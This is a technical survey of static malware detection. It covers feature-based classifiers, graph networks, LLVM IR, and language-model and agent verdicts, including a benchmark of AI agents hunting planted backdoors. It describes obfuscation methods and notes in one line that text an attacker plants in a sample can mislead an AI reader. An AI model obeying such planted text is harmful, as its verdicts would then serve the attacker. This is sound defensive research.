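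The two approaches differed little in recall but greatly in the resources they required. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a much newer comparison, shows a clearer advantage for the feature approach. It trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 files from the 2017 EMBER data and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number with a maximum of 1. Decision trees trained on EMBER features and MalConv both reached 0.99 on files from the same collection. On files dated 2019 to 2022, the trees fell to 0.78 and MalConv to 0.52. These later files came from a different collection, so age may not explain the whole drop.

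EMBER2024 is the most recent of the large public datasets. Joyce and colleagues' tree classifier detected 94.48% of the malware in its test set at a false positive rate of 1%. This is lower than the 98.2% from 2018, but the new dataset covers six file formats and includes malware that only five products flagged, so the lower figure isn't evidence that detection has become worse. If 100 in every million files were malicious, only about 1% of the files flagged at that false positive rate would be malware.

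Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. For these files, they reported two measures that summarize performance across all thresholds, but not recall at a fixed false positive rate. ROC AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. PR AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%.

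| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all test files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| First missed by antivirus products | 6,315 | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |
| From families absent in training | 2,709 | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |

Part of the fall in PR AUC comes from the lower base rate, because there are now far fewer malicious files among the same 303,000 harmless ones. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, implies that the chance of ranking a harmless file above a malicious one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%, or fifteenfold. The base rate also can't explain why the classifier did worse on the missed files than on the new families, which were rarer still. The classifier thus had the most trouble with files missed by the same antivirus products whose votes had supplied its labels. The scores also varied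 considerably between file types.

### What the classifier has learned

A good test score shows that a classifier can separate two collections of files, but the classifier may be relying on a difference between them that is unrelated to harm. Researchers have found several cases of this by testing classifiers on files from another source.

The Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool from 2012, used seven features, including the number of sections and the size of the debugging data. Its harmless training files were mostly parts of Windows itself. Critics suspected that it had learned to distinguish Windows components from everything else, which would make any third-party program look malicious. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test set, it flagged 53% of the harmless files. They noted that its training data were several years old, so the bias toward Windows files may not be the only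 cause.

Raff and colleagues, who developed MalConv, had run into the same problem. Many earlier studies took harmless files from a fresh Windows installation and malware from a public archive. Models trained on these files learned to recognize "from Microsoft" rather than "harmless", and failed on a second collection that an antivirus company had gathered from real use. Models trained on the company's files also worked on the public ones, so the researchers trained MalConv only on the company's data and tested it on both collections.

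Max pooling makes it possible to trace which parts of a file influence MalConv's output, because each filter's result comes from one identifiable window. In 224 files from the public collection, about 59% of the influential windows were in the PE header, which describes how the file was built, and only 14% were in the two sections that normally hold a program's code. The second figure may be somewhat low, because code can also sit elsewhere, such as in a packed section. Earlier models based on short byte sequences got almost all their information from the header.

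A classifier could use the compilation date in the header to separate malicious files from harmless ones without any information about what the programs do. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this date with the date on which VirusTotal first received each Windows file in EMBER2024. The median gap was 204 days for harmless files and 3,157 days, more than eight years, for malicious ones. Many of the compilation dates are false, because some malware authors forge them and some ordinary build systems replace them with a fixed value so that compiling the same source twice gives identical files. Raff and Kapoor did not train a malware detector to test whether it would use the date.

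Deleting the compilation date from the feature list may not remove the cue. Raff and Kapoor deleted it and trained a classifier to predict whether that date lay within 30 days of the file's first appearance. The classifier reached an ROC AUC of 0.97, although the remaining features included some other timing information, such as the gap between the signature date and the compilation date.

*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) provides evidence that adding more varied training data does not always help. Classifiers using EMBER features did much worse on the ERMDS collection when they had not been trained on it, but adding ERMDS to the training data made them less accurate on SOREL-20M. Each collection apparently has its own patterns, and what a classifier learns from one can cause errors on another.

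Incidental cues can still be useful to an antivirus company. If most malware in circulation lacks a valid signature and most commercial software has one, then a missing signature is evidence about an incoming file. But it is evidence about where the file came from, not what the program does, and it counts against every hobbyist or small company that distributes unsigned software.

### Source code from a language model

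A Python script written by a language model has no header, import table, sections, signature or compilation date. The EMBER2024 software can still process the script, but it fills in only the first 696 of its 2,568 features, which cover size, byte counts, entropy and text patterns, and sets the rest to zero. Joyce and colleagues showed that classifiers using these 696 features alone can work well on PDF documents and Linux programs when trained on those formats. Their dataset covers six formats, none of which is source code.

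These numbers probably also wouldn't separate harmful source code from harmless code. If the ransomware and the backup tool were written in the same language and used much the same library calls, they would have similar byte counts and entropy. The text patterns might pick up a payment demand, as a YARA rule would. MalConv would divide a 1,500-byte script into three windows, none of which would resemble the executables it was trained on.

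Compiling the code first would supply the missing features, but they would mainly describe the computer that compiled it. If the same person compiles the ransomware and the backup tool on the same afternoon, both files have a recent date, the same compiler traces and no signature. The classifier can then distinguish them only by their imports, strings and code, and the two programs import many of the same functions. A classifier that treats these shared traits of date, compiler and missing signature as suspicious would also flag harmless home-made programs, which have them too.

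Labelling files by antivirus votes does not transfer to model output either. The votes become informative over weeks, as companies receive copies of a file and update their products. A program that a model wrote a few seconds ago has no such history, and won't acquire one if it never leaves the user's computer. Training a classifier on model output therefore requires labels from elsewhere, such as expert review or malicious source code that has leaked or been published.

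## Classifiers trained on program structure and compiler representations

A classifier trained on raw bytes has no direct information about the order in which instructions run or how data moves through the program. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a neural network trained this way learns correlations in byte frequencies rather than the program's logic. Other classifiers use a graph of the program or a compiler's intermediate representation. These inputs exclude file headers and the dates in them, although the compiler still affects the structure of the code.

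### From a program to a graph

Suppose the backup tool contains this C function, which adds a file's size to a running total and gives a warning when the total passes 1,000 megabytes:

```
/* Add one file to the backup. Sizes are in megabytes. */
int add_file(int total, int size) {
    int sum = total + size;
    if (sum > 1000)
        warn(sum);
    return sum;
}
```

The function has three basic blocks. Block A adds the two numbers and compares the sum with 1,000, block B calls `warn`, and block C returns the sum. A control-flow graph has a node for each block and an arrow for each possible move between blocks, which here means A to B, A to C, and B to C. It includes both outcomes of the comparison, even if only one ever occurs.

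A call graph has one node for each function and an arrow from each caller to the function it calls, so `add_file` points to `warn`. A data-flow graph links the place where a program computes a value to the places that use it. Here `total` and `size` lead to `sum`, which leads to the comparison, the warning and the returned value. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that each kind of graph captures a different aspect of a program's behaviour. The control-flow graph of the file-encrypting program would show that encryption happens inside a loop, but only the data-flow graph would show whether the key reaches a network call.

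The simplest way to use a graph is to compute numerical features from it. *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025), a survey of malware detection for internet-connected devices, describes two systems that reduce control-flow graphs to 23 numbers, including the counts of nodes and edges and the lengths of shortest paths. Decision trees can use these numbers directly, but the numbers describe only the shape of the code. A loop that encrypts files can have the same shape as one that prints them.

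### Message passing

A graph neural network uses the contents of the blocks as well as the connections between them. Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that describes the instructions in its block. In a round of message passing, the network computes a new vector for every node from the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. Baral, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, use this formula:

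new h(v) = σ( Σ w(u,v) · h(u) · W )

In the sum, u ranges over node v and its neighbours. The vector h(u) is the current vector of node u, and W is a table of learned weights shared by all nodes. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The factor w(u,v) equals 1 ÷ √(d(u) × d(v)), where d is one more than a node's number of connections. This factor prevents nodes with many neighbours from accumulating very large values.

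For example, three blocks from the file-encrypting program could form a chain with connections in both directions. Each block's vector is a single number that starts at 1 if the block deletes a file and at 0 otherwise, and W is 1.

| Block | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists files | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Encrypts a copy | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Deletes the original | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

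In the first round, the encrypting block receives 1 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.41, from the deleting block. After the second round, the listing block's number also reflects the deletion, which is two steps away. Real networks use vectors of perhaps hundreds of numbers, so each block's vector can hold information about many nearby operations. More rounds bring in information from further away but tend to make the blocks' vectors more alike.

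To score the whole program, the network combines the node vectors into one, which is called pooling. The simplest way is to average them, which gives 0.31 in the example. A final layer multiplies the pooled numbers by learned weights and adds them up. The network can then convert the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula as for decision trees. Training adjusts the final weights and W together to bring the score closer to the correct label.

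### Sorting malware into families

Baral and colleagues apply message passing to short stretches of Windows malware. They start from calls to sensitive operating-system functions, such as one that changes the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. They then trace backwards from each call through the control-flow graph to points that could lead to it, and keep the shortest routes. Each route becomes a small graph that represents one behaviour.

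They replace addresses, registers and constants with general symbols, so that a different choice of register does not make two blocks look unrelated. A small transformer then turns each block's instructions into a vector. They also examined about 50 samples of each malware family by hand and wrote rules that give blocks a threat score s between 0 and 1. This score is one of the numbers in a block's vector, and it also determines the block's weight in pooling:

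graph vector = Σ s(v) · h(v) ÷ Σ s(v)

The graph network assigned 99.00% of samples to the correct family out of 43. A second network, which processes a program's behaviours as a sequence, reached 99.61%, and a combination of the two reached 99.87%. Three earlier methods, which Baral and colleagues rebuilt because the original code was unavailable, scored between 83.7% and 93.9%.

These percentages do not measure how well the system distinguishes malware from harmless code. Every sample belonged to a malware family, so the evaluation gives no false positive rate. The threat scores would also be a poor basis for detection. The system rescales them within each program, so the most suspicious behaviour in a harmless program could score as high as the most suspicious behaviour in ransomware. The method was also not purely static, because sandbox reports helped determine which calls to start from.

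Baral and colleagues also compared the behaviours that most influenced the sequence network with those they had marked as malicious by hand. In ten samples, the network's top behaviours covered 80 to 100% of the marked ones. But the hand-made scores were already part of the network's input, so some agreement was built in. For a sample of the Mydoom worm, the ten most influential behaviours were routine operations that a backup tool also performs when it uploads its copies, such as moving to a position in a file, writing to files and sending data over a network.

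### Function embeddings

Much malware reuses code, so an analyst may want to know whether a new binary contains a function from a known malicious program. A hash of the function's bytes rarely helps, because a different compiler or optimization setting produces different bytes. A function embedding is a vector that represents one function, computed by a model trained to produce nearly the same vector despite such changes.

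The training data come from compiling the same source code in many ways. Two compiled versions of one function form a matching pair, and versions of two different functions form a non-matching pair. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of non-matching pairs further apart. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

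The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, while the denominator adjusts for their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. To search for known malicious functions, a tool computes a vector for every function in the new binary and looks for close matches in a library of stored vectors. The functions in the library need to be chosen carefully, because a match with a standard compression routine indicates only that both programs compress data.

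Comparing every function in one program with every function in millions of others takes too long. *KEENHash* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead represents each program as a single fixed-length vector of 8 kilobytes. The system decompiles the binary, uses a language model to compute an embedding for each function, groups similar functions, and records the groups in the vector. It made 5.3 billion program comparisons in under seven minutes. The faster of two tools that compare programs function by function would need an estimated 56 days.

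Liu and colleagues also used these vectors to detect malware, by giving each program the label of its nearest neighbours in a database of 171,075 binaries. The system made no errors on the malware for internet-connected devices or on the harmless programs they tested, but the database contained other programs from the same collections, which makes close matches likely. They excluded packed programs unless they were easy to unpack. They also warn that accuracy could fall if the source code is heavily rewritten or if the compiler inlines aggressively, copying one function into another.

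*EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for matching functions, most of them based on learned embeddings, on several kinds of difference between versions of a function. Rewritten code is the kind that matters most for AI output. The figures below are ROC AUC, the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Difference between the two versions | Code tested | ROC AUC across the nine methods |
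|---|---|---|
| Compiler, compiler version or optimization level | Linux malware | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Obfuscation | Ordinary open-source software | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Separate authors solving the same problem | Programming-contest entries | 0.53 to 0.86 |

HermesSim, a graph network, was the best method on obfuscated code, with a perfect score of 1.00, but it scored only 0.70 on the contest entries. No method ranked a correct match first on those entries more than 34% of the time. Most function-matching methods are designed to recognize the same source code when it has been compiled differently, and two solutions to one problem may share little code.

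If a language model writes the file-encrypting program from scratch, its functions may resemble known ransomware only as much as one contest entry resembles another. Code that a model copies almost word for word from published malware would be much easier to detect. Fan and colleagues did not test AI-written code, so the contest results only suggest how these methods would perform on it.

### One function in LLVM IR

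Compiling code to LLVM IR is a different way to reduce variation, because the compiler rewrites the code in a standard form before a classifier processes it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes LLVM as a compiler infrastructure built around a typed, low-level representation that many source languages and processor types share. Each language has a separate front end that translates it into IR, and optimization passes then rewrite the IR.

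Without optimization, Clang, the LLVM compiler for C, translates `add_file` roughly as follows. Both listings omit minor annotations.

```
define i32 @add_file(i32 %0, i32 %1) {
  %3 = alloca i32
  %4 = alloca i32
  %5 = alloca i32
  store i32 %0, ptr %3
  store i32 %1, ptr %4
  %6 = load i32, ptr %3
  %7 = load i32, ptr %4
  %8 = add i32 %6, %7
  store i32 %8, ptr %5
  %9 = load i32, ptr %5
  %10 = icmp sgt i32 %9, 1000
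  br i1 %10, label %11, label %13
11:
  %12 = load i32, ptr %5
  call void @warn(i32 %12)
  br label %13
13:
  %14 = load i32, ptr %5
  ret i32 %14
}
```

The type `i32` is a 32-bit integer. `alloca` reserves memory for a variable, and `store` and `load` write and read it. `icmp sgt` tests whether one number is greater than another, and `br` jumps to another block. Exactly one instruction assigns each numbered value. This convention, called static single assignment, makes data flow easy to follow because every use of `%8` refers to the result of the same addition.

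Optimization removes the unnecessary trips through memory, which reduces 17 instructions to six:

```
define i32 @add_file(i32 %0, i32 %1) {
  %3 = add i32 %1, %0
  %4 = icmp sgt i32 %3, 1000
  br i1 %4, label %5, label %6
5:
  call void @warn(i32 %3)
  br label %6
6:
  ret i32 %3
}
```

The addition, the comparison with 1,000, the call and the return all remain, as do the three blocks and their connections. The data flow is now easier to see because `%3` goes directly to the comparison, the warning and the return. The first translation removed the comment and layout. It also removed the names `total`, `size` and `sum`, which a compiler keeps only as optional debugging information. Neither listing shows that the numbers are megabytes.

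The names `add_file` and `warn` remain because the linker needs them to connect separately compiled files, but a later step can remove many such names from the finished binary. The call remains partly because `warn` is in another file. If both functions were in the same file, the optimizer might copy `warn`'s instructions into `add_file` and remove the call.

### Independence from language and style

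A programmer could write the same function without the variable `sum`, by adding `size` to `total` and then using `total` throughout. The unoptimized IR would differ slightly, but the optimized version should be the same. Compiling with optimization removes many differences in style, including indentation, naming and the use of temporary variables. A classifier trained on optimized IR therefore can't rely on these habits, whether the code's author is a person or a language model.

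Because front ends for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages all produce LLVM IR, a classifier trained on malware written in C could in principle also judge a Rust program. But programs that do the same thing can still have different IR. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026), which uses AI-assisted proofs to check translations from C to Rust, compares two versions of a function that looks for duplicates in a list. The Rust version receives the list together with its length, copies it into one of Rust's own list types, and uses Rust's library to sort and search it, so its IR has different data structures and library calls from the C version's.

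Optimization also rarely changes the author's choice of algorithm. A program can find duplicates by sorting a list and comparing neighbours, or by comparing every pair of items, and the IR will normally differ between the two. Standard IR would therefore help with variation in compilation and style, but much less with the differences between separate solutions that made the contest entries hard to match.

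An analyst who has only a binary can reconstruct approximate IR from it. *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (2024) uses the decompiler RetDec for this and turns each function into a graph of its basic blocks. *ReGraph* (2025) also re-optimizes the reconstructed code before comparing it, to reduce differences that the original compiler settings introduced. Both systems look for similar functions and do not train a classifier to separate malware from harmless programs, so their results don't show how well IR would work for that purpose.

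Training such a classifier on IR compiled directly from source code would require a lot of malware source code that still compiles, which is scarce, at least in C. Fan and colleagues had difficulty finding it, and their collection contains only 61 malware projects, which they compiled in different ways to produce 2,905 binaries. Reconstructed IR would provide many more examples, but it contains decompilation errors that IR compiled from AI-generated code would not have.

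### Language models and altered IR

*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models can judge deliberately obfuscated LLVM IR. The samples were 40 C functions, 20 vulnerable and 20 safe, from the vulnerability research dataset Devign. None were malware, although the paper's title refers to malware detection. Böke and Torka edited the functions by hand so that they would compile, for example by adding missing type definitions. They then used Obfuscator-LLVM to make four changes to the IR that preserve the code's behavior.

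| Change | What happens to the code |
|---|---|
| Control-flow flattening | A central loop decides which block runs next, which hides the original order |
| Bogus control flow | Extra branches appear that the program never takes |
| Instruction substitution | Longer equivalents replace simple operations |
| Basic-block splitting | Jumps divide a block into smaller ones |

Böke and Torka cite ANEL, a backdoor linked to the hacking group APT10, as real malware that used control-flow flattening. Flattening would directly affect a graph network because it connects previously distant blocks through a central loop. The test instead used three language models that read the IR as text: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Böke and Torka asked each model whether the code was secure and, if not, why. They repeated the question three times for every function and used the majority answer.

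| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | Safe functions flagged before (of 20) | Safe functions flagged after (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 77.2% | 51.6% | 85% | 80% | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 65.2% | 55.1% | 75% | 80% | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 70% | 90% | 8 | 14 |

In Böke and Torka's figures, obfuscation mostly made models mistake safe functions for vulnerable ones, although they conclude the reverse. After obfuscation, two of the three models detected more of the vulnerable functions and the third detected one fewer, while all three raised more false alarms. The models each flagged between 29 and 32 of the 40 obfuscated functions. Flagging all 40 would have given a precision of 50%, so the models' answers contained little information about which functions were vulnerable.

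The prompt may have caused some of these false alarms, because it described the altered code as obfuscated, which could have made the models more suspicious. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the IR changes. The models received C source, ordinary IR and altered IR, but Böke and Torka report only one set of "before" figures and do not say whether these are for source or ordinary IR. They also pooled the results for the four changes, so readers can't tell which one reduced performance the most. With 20 functions in each group, one different answer changes recall by five percentage points.

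The results are therefore weak evidence about malware detection, and they concern models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have replaced. They do illustrate how ordinary and hostile uses of a compiler differ. Optimization makes different versions of a function more alike, whereas Obfuscator-LLVM uses the same stage of compilation to make a function look different from its original form.

### Compiling what a language model writes

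If AI-written source code compiles, an examiner can build every sample with the same compiler and settings. This removes the variation in compilation that function embeddings have to account for in binaries from unknown sources.

A compiler needs complete code and the declarations of everything the code uses. `add_file` compiles only if the file also declares `warn`, and a full program may need dozens of libraries in compatible versions. Chat models often supply only a fragment of a project. The examiner could invent the missing declarations, as Böke and Torka did for their 40 functions, but a wrong guess can change what the code does.

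*SymLift* (2026) avoids compilation by having a neural model write LLVM-like IR for incomplete code fragments. A rule-based tool then searches facts extracted from the IR for vulnerabilities. The IR may be malformed, and *SymLift* cautions that a completed analysis does not show that the IR means the same as the original fragment. A verdict could therefore be correct for the IR but wrong for the original code.

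Many scripting languages have no usual route to LLVM IR. Python, JavaScript and shell scripts normally run in an interpreter, and tools that convert scripts to IR often support only part of a language. The examiner can instead build graphs directly from the source code. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes how tools parse source code to build syntax trees, control-flow graphs and data-flow graphs. One of its examples, LuaTaint, uses syntax trees and control-flow graphs to find vulnerabilities in Lua scripts. These graphs do not require a compiler, but they lack the standard form that optimization gives to IR, and a classifier may need separate training for each language.

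Building a project can also run some of its code. Compiling a single C file with Clang does not execute the program, but many projects come with build instructions that can run arbitrary commands. A Rust package, for example, can include a build script that the standard build tool compiles and runs before it compiles the package itself. If a language model also wrote the build script, the script could contain the operations the examiner is looking for. The examiner therefore has to read the build files first or build the project in isolation, which still runs part of the untrusted code before the static analysis begins.

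## Language models that read code and give a verdict

A language model can read source code as text, including fragments that do not compile. Its training data usually includes many descriptions of malware, so an analyst can ask it for a verdict without first collecting labeled files. It can also give reasons for its verdict, which the analyst can check against the code.

### From code to a verdict

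If the program is a binary, a decompiler first reconstructs approximate source code. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that most studies use Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, or IDA Pro, a commercial one. The reconstruction can be much larger than the original file. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) describe a 187-kilobyte backdoor that became about 2.5 megabytes of text. They had to leave out many files because the decompiled code exceeded the models' input limits.

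Many systems therefore process a long program in parts. For the file-encrypting program, the procedure might go like this:

1. Splitting: software divides the code into functions and sets aside those from known libraries.
2. Summarizing: the model describes each remaining function, for example "lists the files in a folder" or "writes an encrypted copy".
3. Combining: the model receives the summaries, often with a record of which function calls which, and describes the whole program.
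4. Verdict: the model labels the program malicious or harmless and names the functions that support its answer.

The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems. MalParse summarizes Android apps in three stages, from functions to classes to packages. MALSIGHT summarizes functions with a smaller model that its developers trained on ordinary source code and then adapted to decompiled code.

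Each summary leaves something out. If the summary of the encrypting function doesn't mention that it sends the key to a remote address, the last two steps lose one of the few clues that distinguish ransomware from a backup tool. The final verdict also depends on how much weight the model gives each finding. *MARS* (2026) uses a fixed scoring rule for that weighting, so the model only extracts claims about the file. The same claims then always lead to the same verdict, though the model can still extract wrong claims.

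### Describing one ransomware sample

Fujii and Yamagishi (2024), in *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, tested the summarizing step on its own. Their best-known result, an accuracy of up to 90.9%, means the model's descriptions covered 10 of 11 behaviours in a single sample of the Babuk ransomware. It does not measure how often a model can tell malware from harmless code, because they included no harmless programs and did not ask the model for a verdict.

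The 11 behaviours came from Cisco Talos's published analysis of the sample. Ghidra found 107 functions in the program, 62 of which were not library code. Fujii and Yamagishi gave each of the 62 to the May 2023 version of GPT-4 with each of five prompts. Three prompts produced descriptions that covered 10 behaviours, and the other two covered nine. When the model received disassembled instructions instead of decompiled code, the descriptions covered only one to three, so much of the result depended on the decompiler.

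Six analysts then used the descriptions to answer questions about the same sample. They rated the descriptions' practical value at 3.17 out of 4 on average, but no group worked without the descriptions, so the study can't show whether they saved time. Two analysts said they still had to check the code. One of them also found that some explanations linked unrelated code to malware, and attributed this to the instruction to act as a malware analyst. Fujii and Yamagishi had credited another instruction in the prompt, to concentrate on suspicious parts, with making the descriptions more informative about malware.

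### A single prompt

Chawla and Prasad put the whole decompiled program into one prompt and asked the model to answer "True" or "False" with no explanation. They used Windows files from 2017, and all the malware samples were backdoors.

| Model | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 264 of 355 (74%) | 52 of 364 (14%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 177 of 240 (74%) | 144 of 308 (47%) |
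| Codestral | 169 of 234 (72%) | 104 of 169 (62%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 of 240 (85%) | 260 of 330 (79%) |

Llama had the highest recall, but it flagged harmless files almost as often as malicious ones. The comparison is approximate because input limits meant each model received a different set of files.

The same Llama model did much better in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (Efe and Raina, 2026). Efe and Raina compiled 50 malicious and 50 harmless C programs, removed the names, and decompiled each program with Ghidra and with RetDec, another free tool. They had five low-cost models give a brief rationale before their verdict, which had made answers more reliable in pilot tests. With the output of both decompilers in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 0.889. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 0.925, up from 0.889 with either decompiler alone. Using both decompilers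 improved the results of four of the five models.

Efe and Raina attribute the gain to the decompilers' different errors, since one may show clearly what the other obscures. They also prompted the models to flag a program if either version contained convincing evidence, which favors recall and may have contributed to the gain. Most of the remaining errors were missed malware, whereas three of Chawla and Prasad's four models mainly raised false alarms. Whether a model flags too much or too little thus seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the files.

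Thirteen of the 50 malicious programs came from Mirai, a malware family that infects internet-connected devices. Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so the models may have been trained on it. *MalTotal* (2026) checked for this effect in its detector for malicious software packages, using 260 malicious packages released after January 2025. The detector still performed well on packages newer than its model's training data, so earlier exposure to the code probably explains only a small part of its results.

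Short source files are closer to what a language model writes on request. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for the worst model to 0.99 for the best. The models typically found most of the malware but raised many false alarms. For example, a model that found all ten malicious files but also flagged 30 harmless ones would score 0.40. Ten malicious files are too few to rank the better models reliably, and the study did not include the strongest models of 2026.

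### A fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 of their 2017 files, the 100 smallest malicious and 100 smallest harmless ones, to limit cost. Its recall on 120 malware samples from 2025, which belonged to 49 families, rose from 59% to 84%.

False alarms also rose, from four to six of 28 harmless files. With so few files, the increase could be due to chance. Or training may mainly have made the model more likely to answer "True", which would raise both recall and false alarms. Precision stayed at about 94%, but 81% of the test files were malicious, so that figure is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

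### Agents that use a disassembler and decompiler

An agent is a language model that can call tools and choose its next step from their results. It can list a program's functions, decompile one, and look up what calls it. This lets it retrieve information that a single prompt would have to include from the start.

Microsoft introduced an agent of this kind, Project Ire, in 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type, structure and areas of interest. The system then reconstructs the control-flow graph with Ghidra and angr. The language model calls further tools to examine and summarize important functions, and adds each finding to a "chain of evidence" that a person can review. A validator can check the claims in the draft report against this evidence and statements from expert analysts. The system then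 writes its final report and labels the file malicious or harmless. Its tools include sandboxes that analyze memory, so the method isn't purely static.

| Files tested | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers, known to be malicious or harmless | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other Microsoft systems had not classified | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The unclassified files were a much harder test. They were waiting for expert review, and all were newer than the language models' training data. The published rates imply that a little over half were malicious. The earlier filtering produced this high base rate, so the precision of 0.89 applies only to files that remain after it.

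*BinaryAudit*, a public benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests whether agents can find a backdoor in an otherwise ordinary program. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added backdoors to open-source network software and compiled it without symbol names (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026). In most tasks, an agent had to locate the malicious function as well as give the correct verdict. The backdoors were not heavily disguised, and a skilled analyst could have found them fairly easily.

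Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 49% of the backdoors. Across all models, agents reported nonexistent problems in 28% of the tests on clean programs, but the rate varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a false positive rate of 17%, while GPT-5.2-Codex in its "xhigh" setting had no false positives and found 46% of the backdoors. Without that setting, GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9%.

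GPT-5.2-Codex's lack of false positives on clean programs is encouraging, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use requires a false positive rate below 0.001%, and confirming such a rate would take a far larger test. The best scores came from models released by February 2026, and newer models may do better.

An agent can be more reliable when the question is narrower. Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, asked a model with access to Ghidra how a Mirai binary communicates with its controller. It recovered all 20 protocol elements they checked. It also correctly read the values they had changed in a second version, so it wasn't simply recalling the public source code. Some extractions failed until Hasui and colleagues added tools for reading raw bytes and text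 at a given address. These failures came from missing information, so a better model alone would not have fixed them.

### Characteristic errors

Language models can rely too much on names and comments. In one *BinaryAudit* task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor within five minutes by searching for functions able to run system commands. One of these functions still had a name that referred to debugging, and the model's explanation treated that name, together with the ability to run commands, as a typical sign of a backdoor. The name was a useful clue here, but names and comments can be false, and a model that trusts them may base its verdict on them rather than on what the code does.

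A program's intended purpose can mislead a model in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 examined another altered program and found the exact function that ran an attacker's commands. The original software runs commands for a legitimate purpose, and the model mistook the function for that feature. It never traced where the commands came from, which would have shown that they arrived over the network.

Models also report behaviour that is not in the code. Gemini 3 Pro described a way to run commands through a setting in one program, but the source code only reads that setting as a number. Ryan and colleagues measured this kind of error in a second test, using 370 malicious packages in which earlier researchers had marked the malicious lines. The models scored an F1 of 0.69 for naming the general kind of malicious behaviour, but only 0.48 for the specific indicators, of which there were 47 types.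 They missed indicators that depended on context or the author's intent, and reported others that were absent. Models can therefore give wrong reasons for a correct verdict, and Ryan and colleagues recommend using them only to select packages for human review.

Checking each claim separately can catch some of these errors. Project Ire analysed a program designed to disable antivirus software and misidentified one function as a defence against debugging. Its validator marked the claim as unsupported, and the verdict of "malicious" was based on other functions. But a validator can miss a false claim if the decompiler has misrepresented the function, because the claim may match the decompiled code.

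Security tools and other low-level software can look malicious because they perform many of the same operations as malware. An antivirus program inspects other programs and may stop them, and a driver works closely with the operating system. Chawla and Prasad therefore chose their 28 harmless files from 2025 among drivers and system utilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 14% of them before fine-tuning and 21% afterwards. They did not report separate results for security tools, so it is unclear how often the model flags harmless ones.

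Finally, text that an attacker has planted in a sample can mislead a model that reads it.

### The case against relying on language models

In their 2026 paper on generative AI in security, Raff and colleagues argue that current generative AI is at best an incomplete solution for static analysis of binaries. They do not claim that the task is impossible, and they consider it a good test of AI progress because it combines several difficulties. Three of the five authors work at CrowdStrike, a security company.

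Two of these difficulties are the size of the files and the order of the code in them. A single video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, more than twice the size of a standard computer-vision dataset of 1.28 million reduced-size images. A standard transformer cannot process such an input whole, and cutting it short may remove the malicious part. In ordinary text, related passages tend to be close together, and language models seem to favour nearby context. But a program can jump to an instruction far away in the file, and two neighbouring instructions may never run one after the other.

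These objections apply most strongly to a model that receives the entire file at once. An agent can follow jumps through a control-flow graph and read one function at a time. But it has to choose which functions to read, and Grabowski and colleagues found that agents often chose badly. Some agents decompiled functions at random or filled their context windows with code from ordinary libraries, and never reached the backdoor. Both problems are smaller for a script that a language model has just written, because it is usually short and needs no decompiler.

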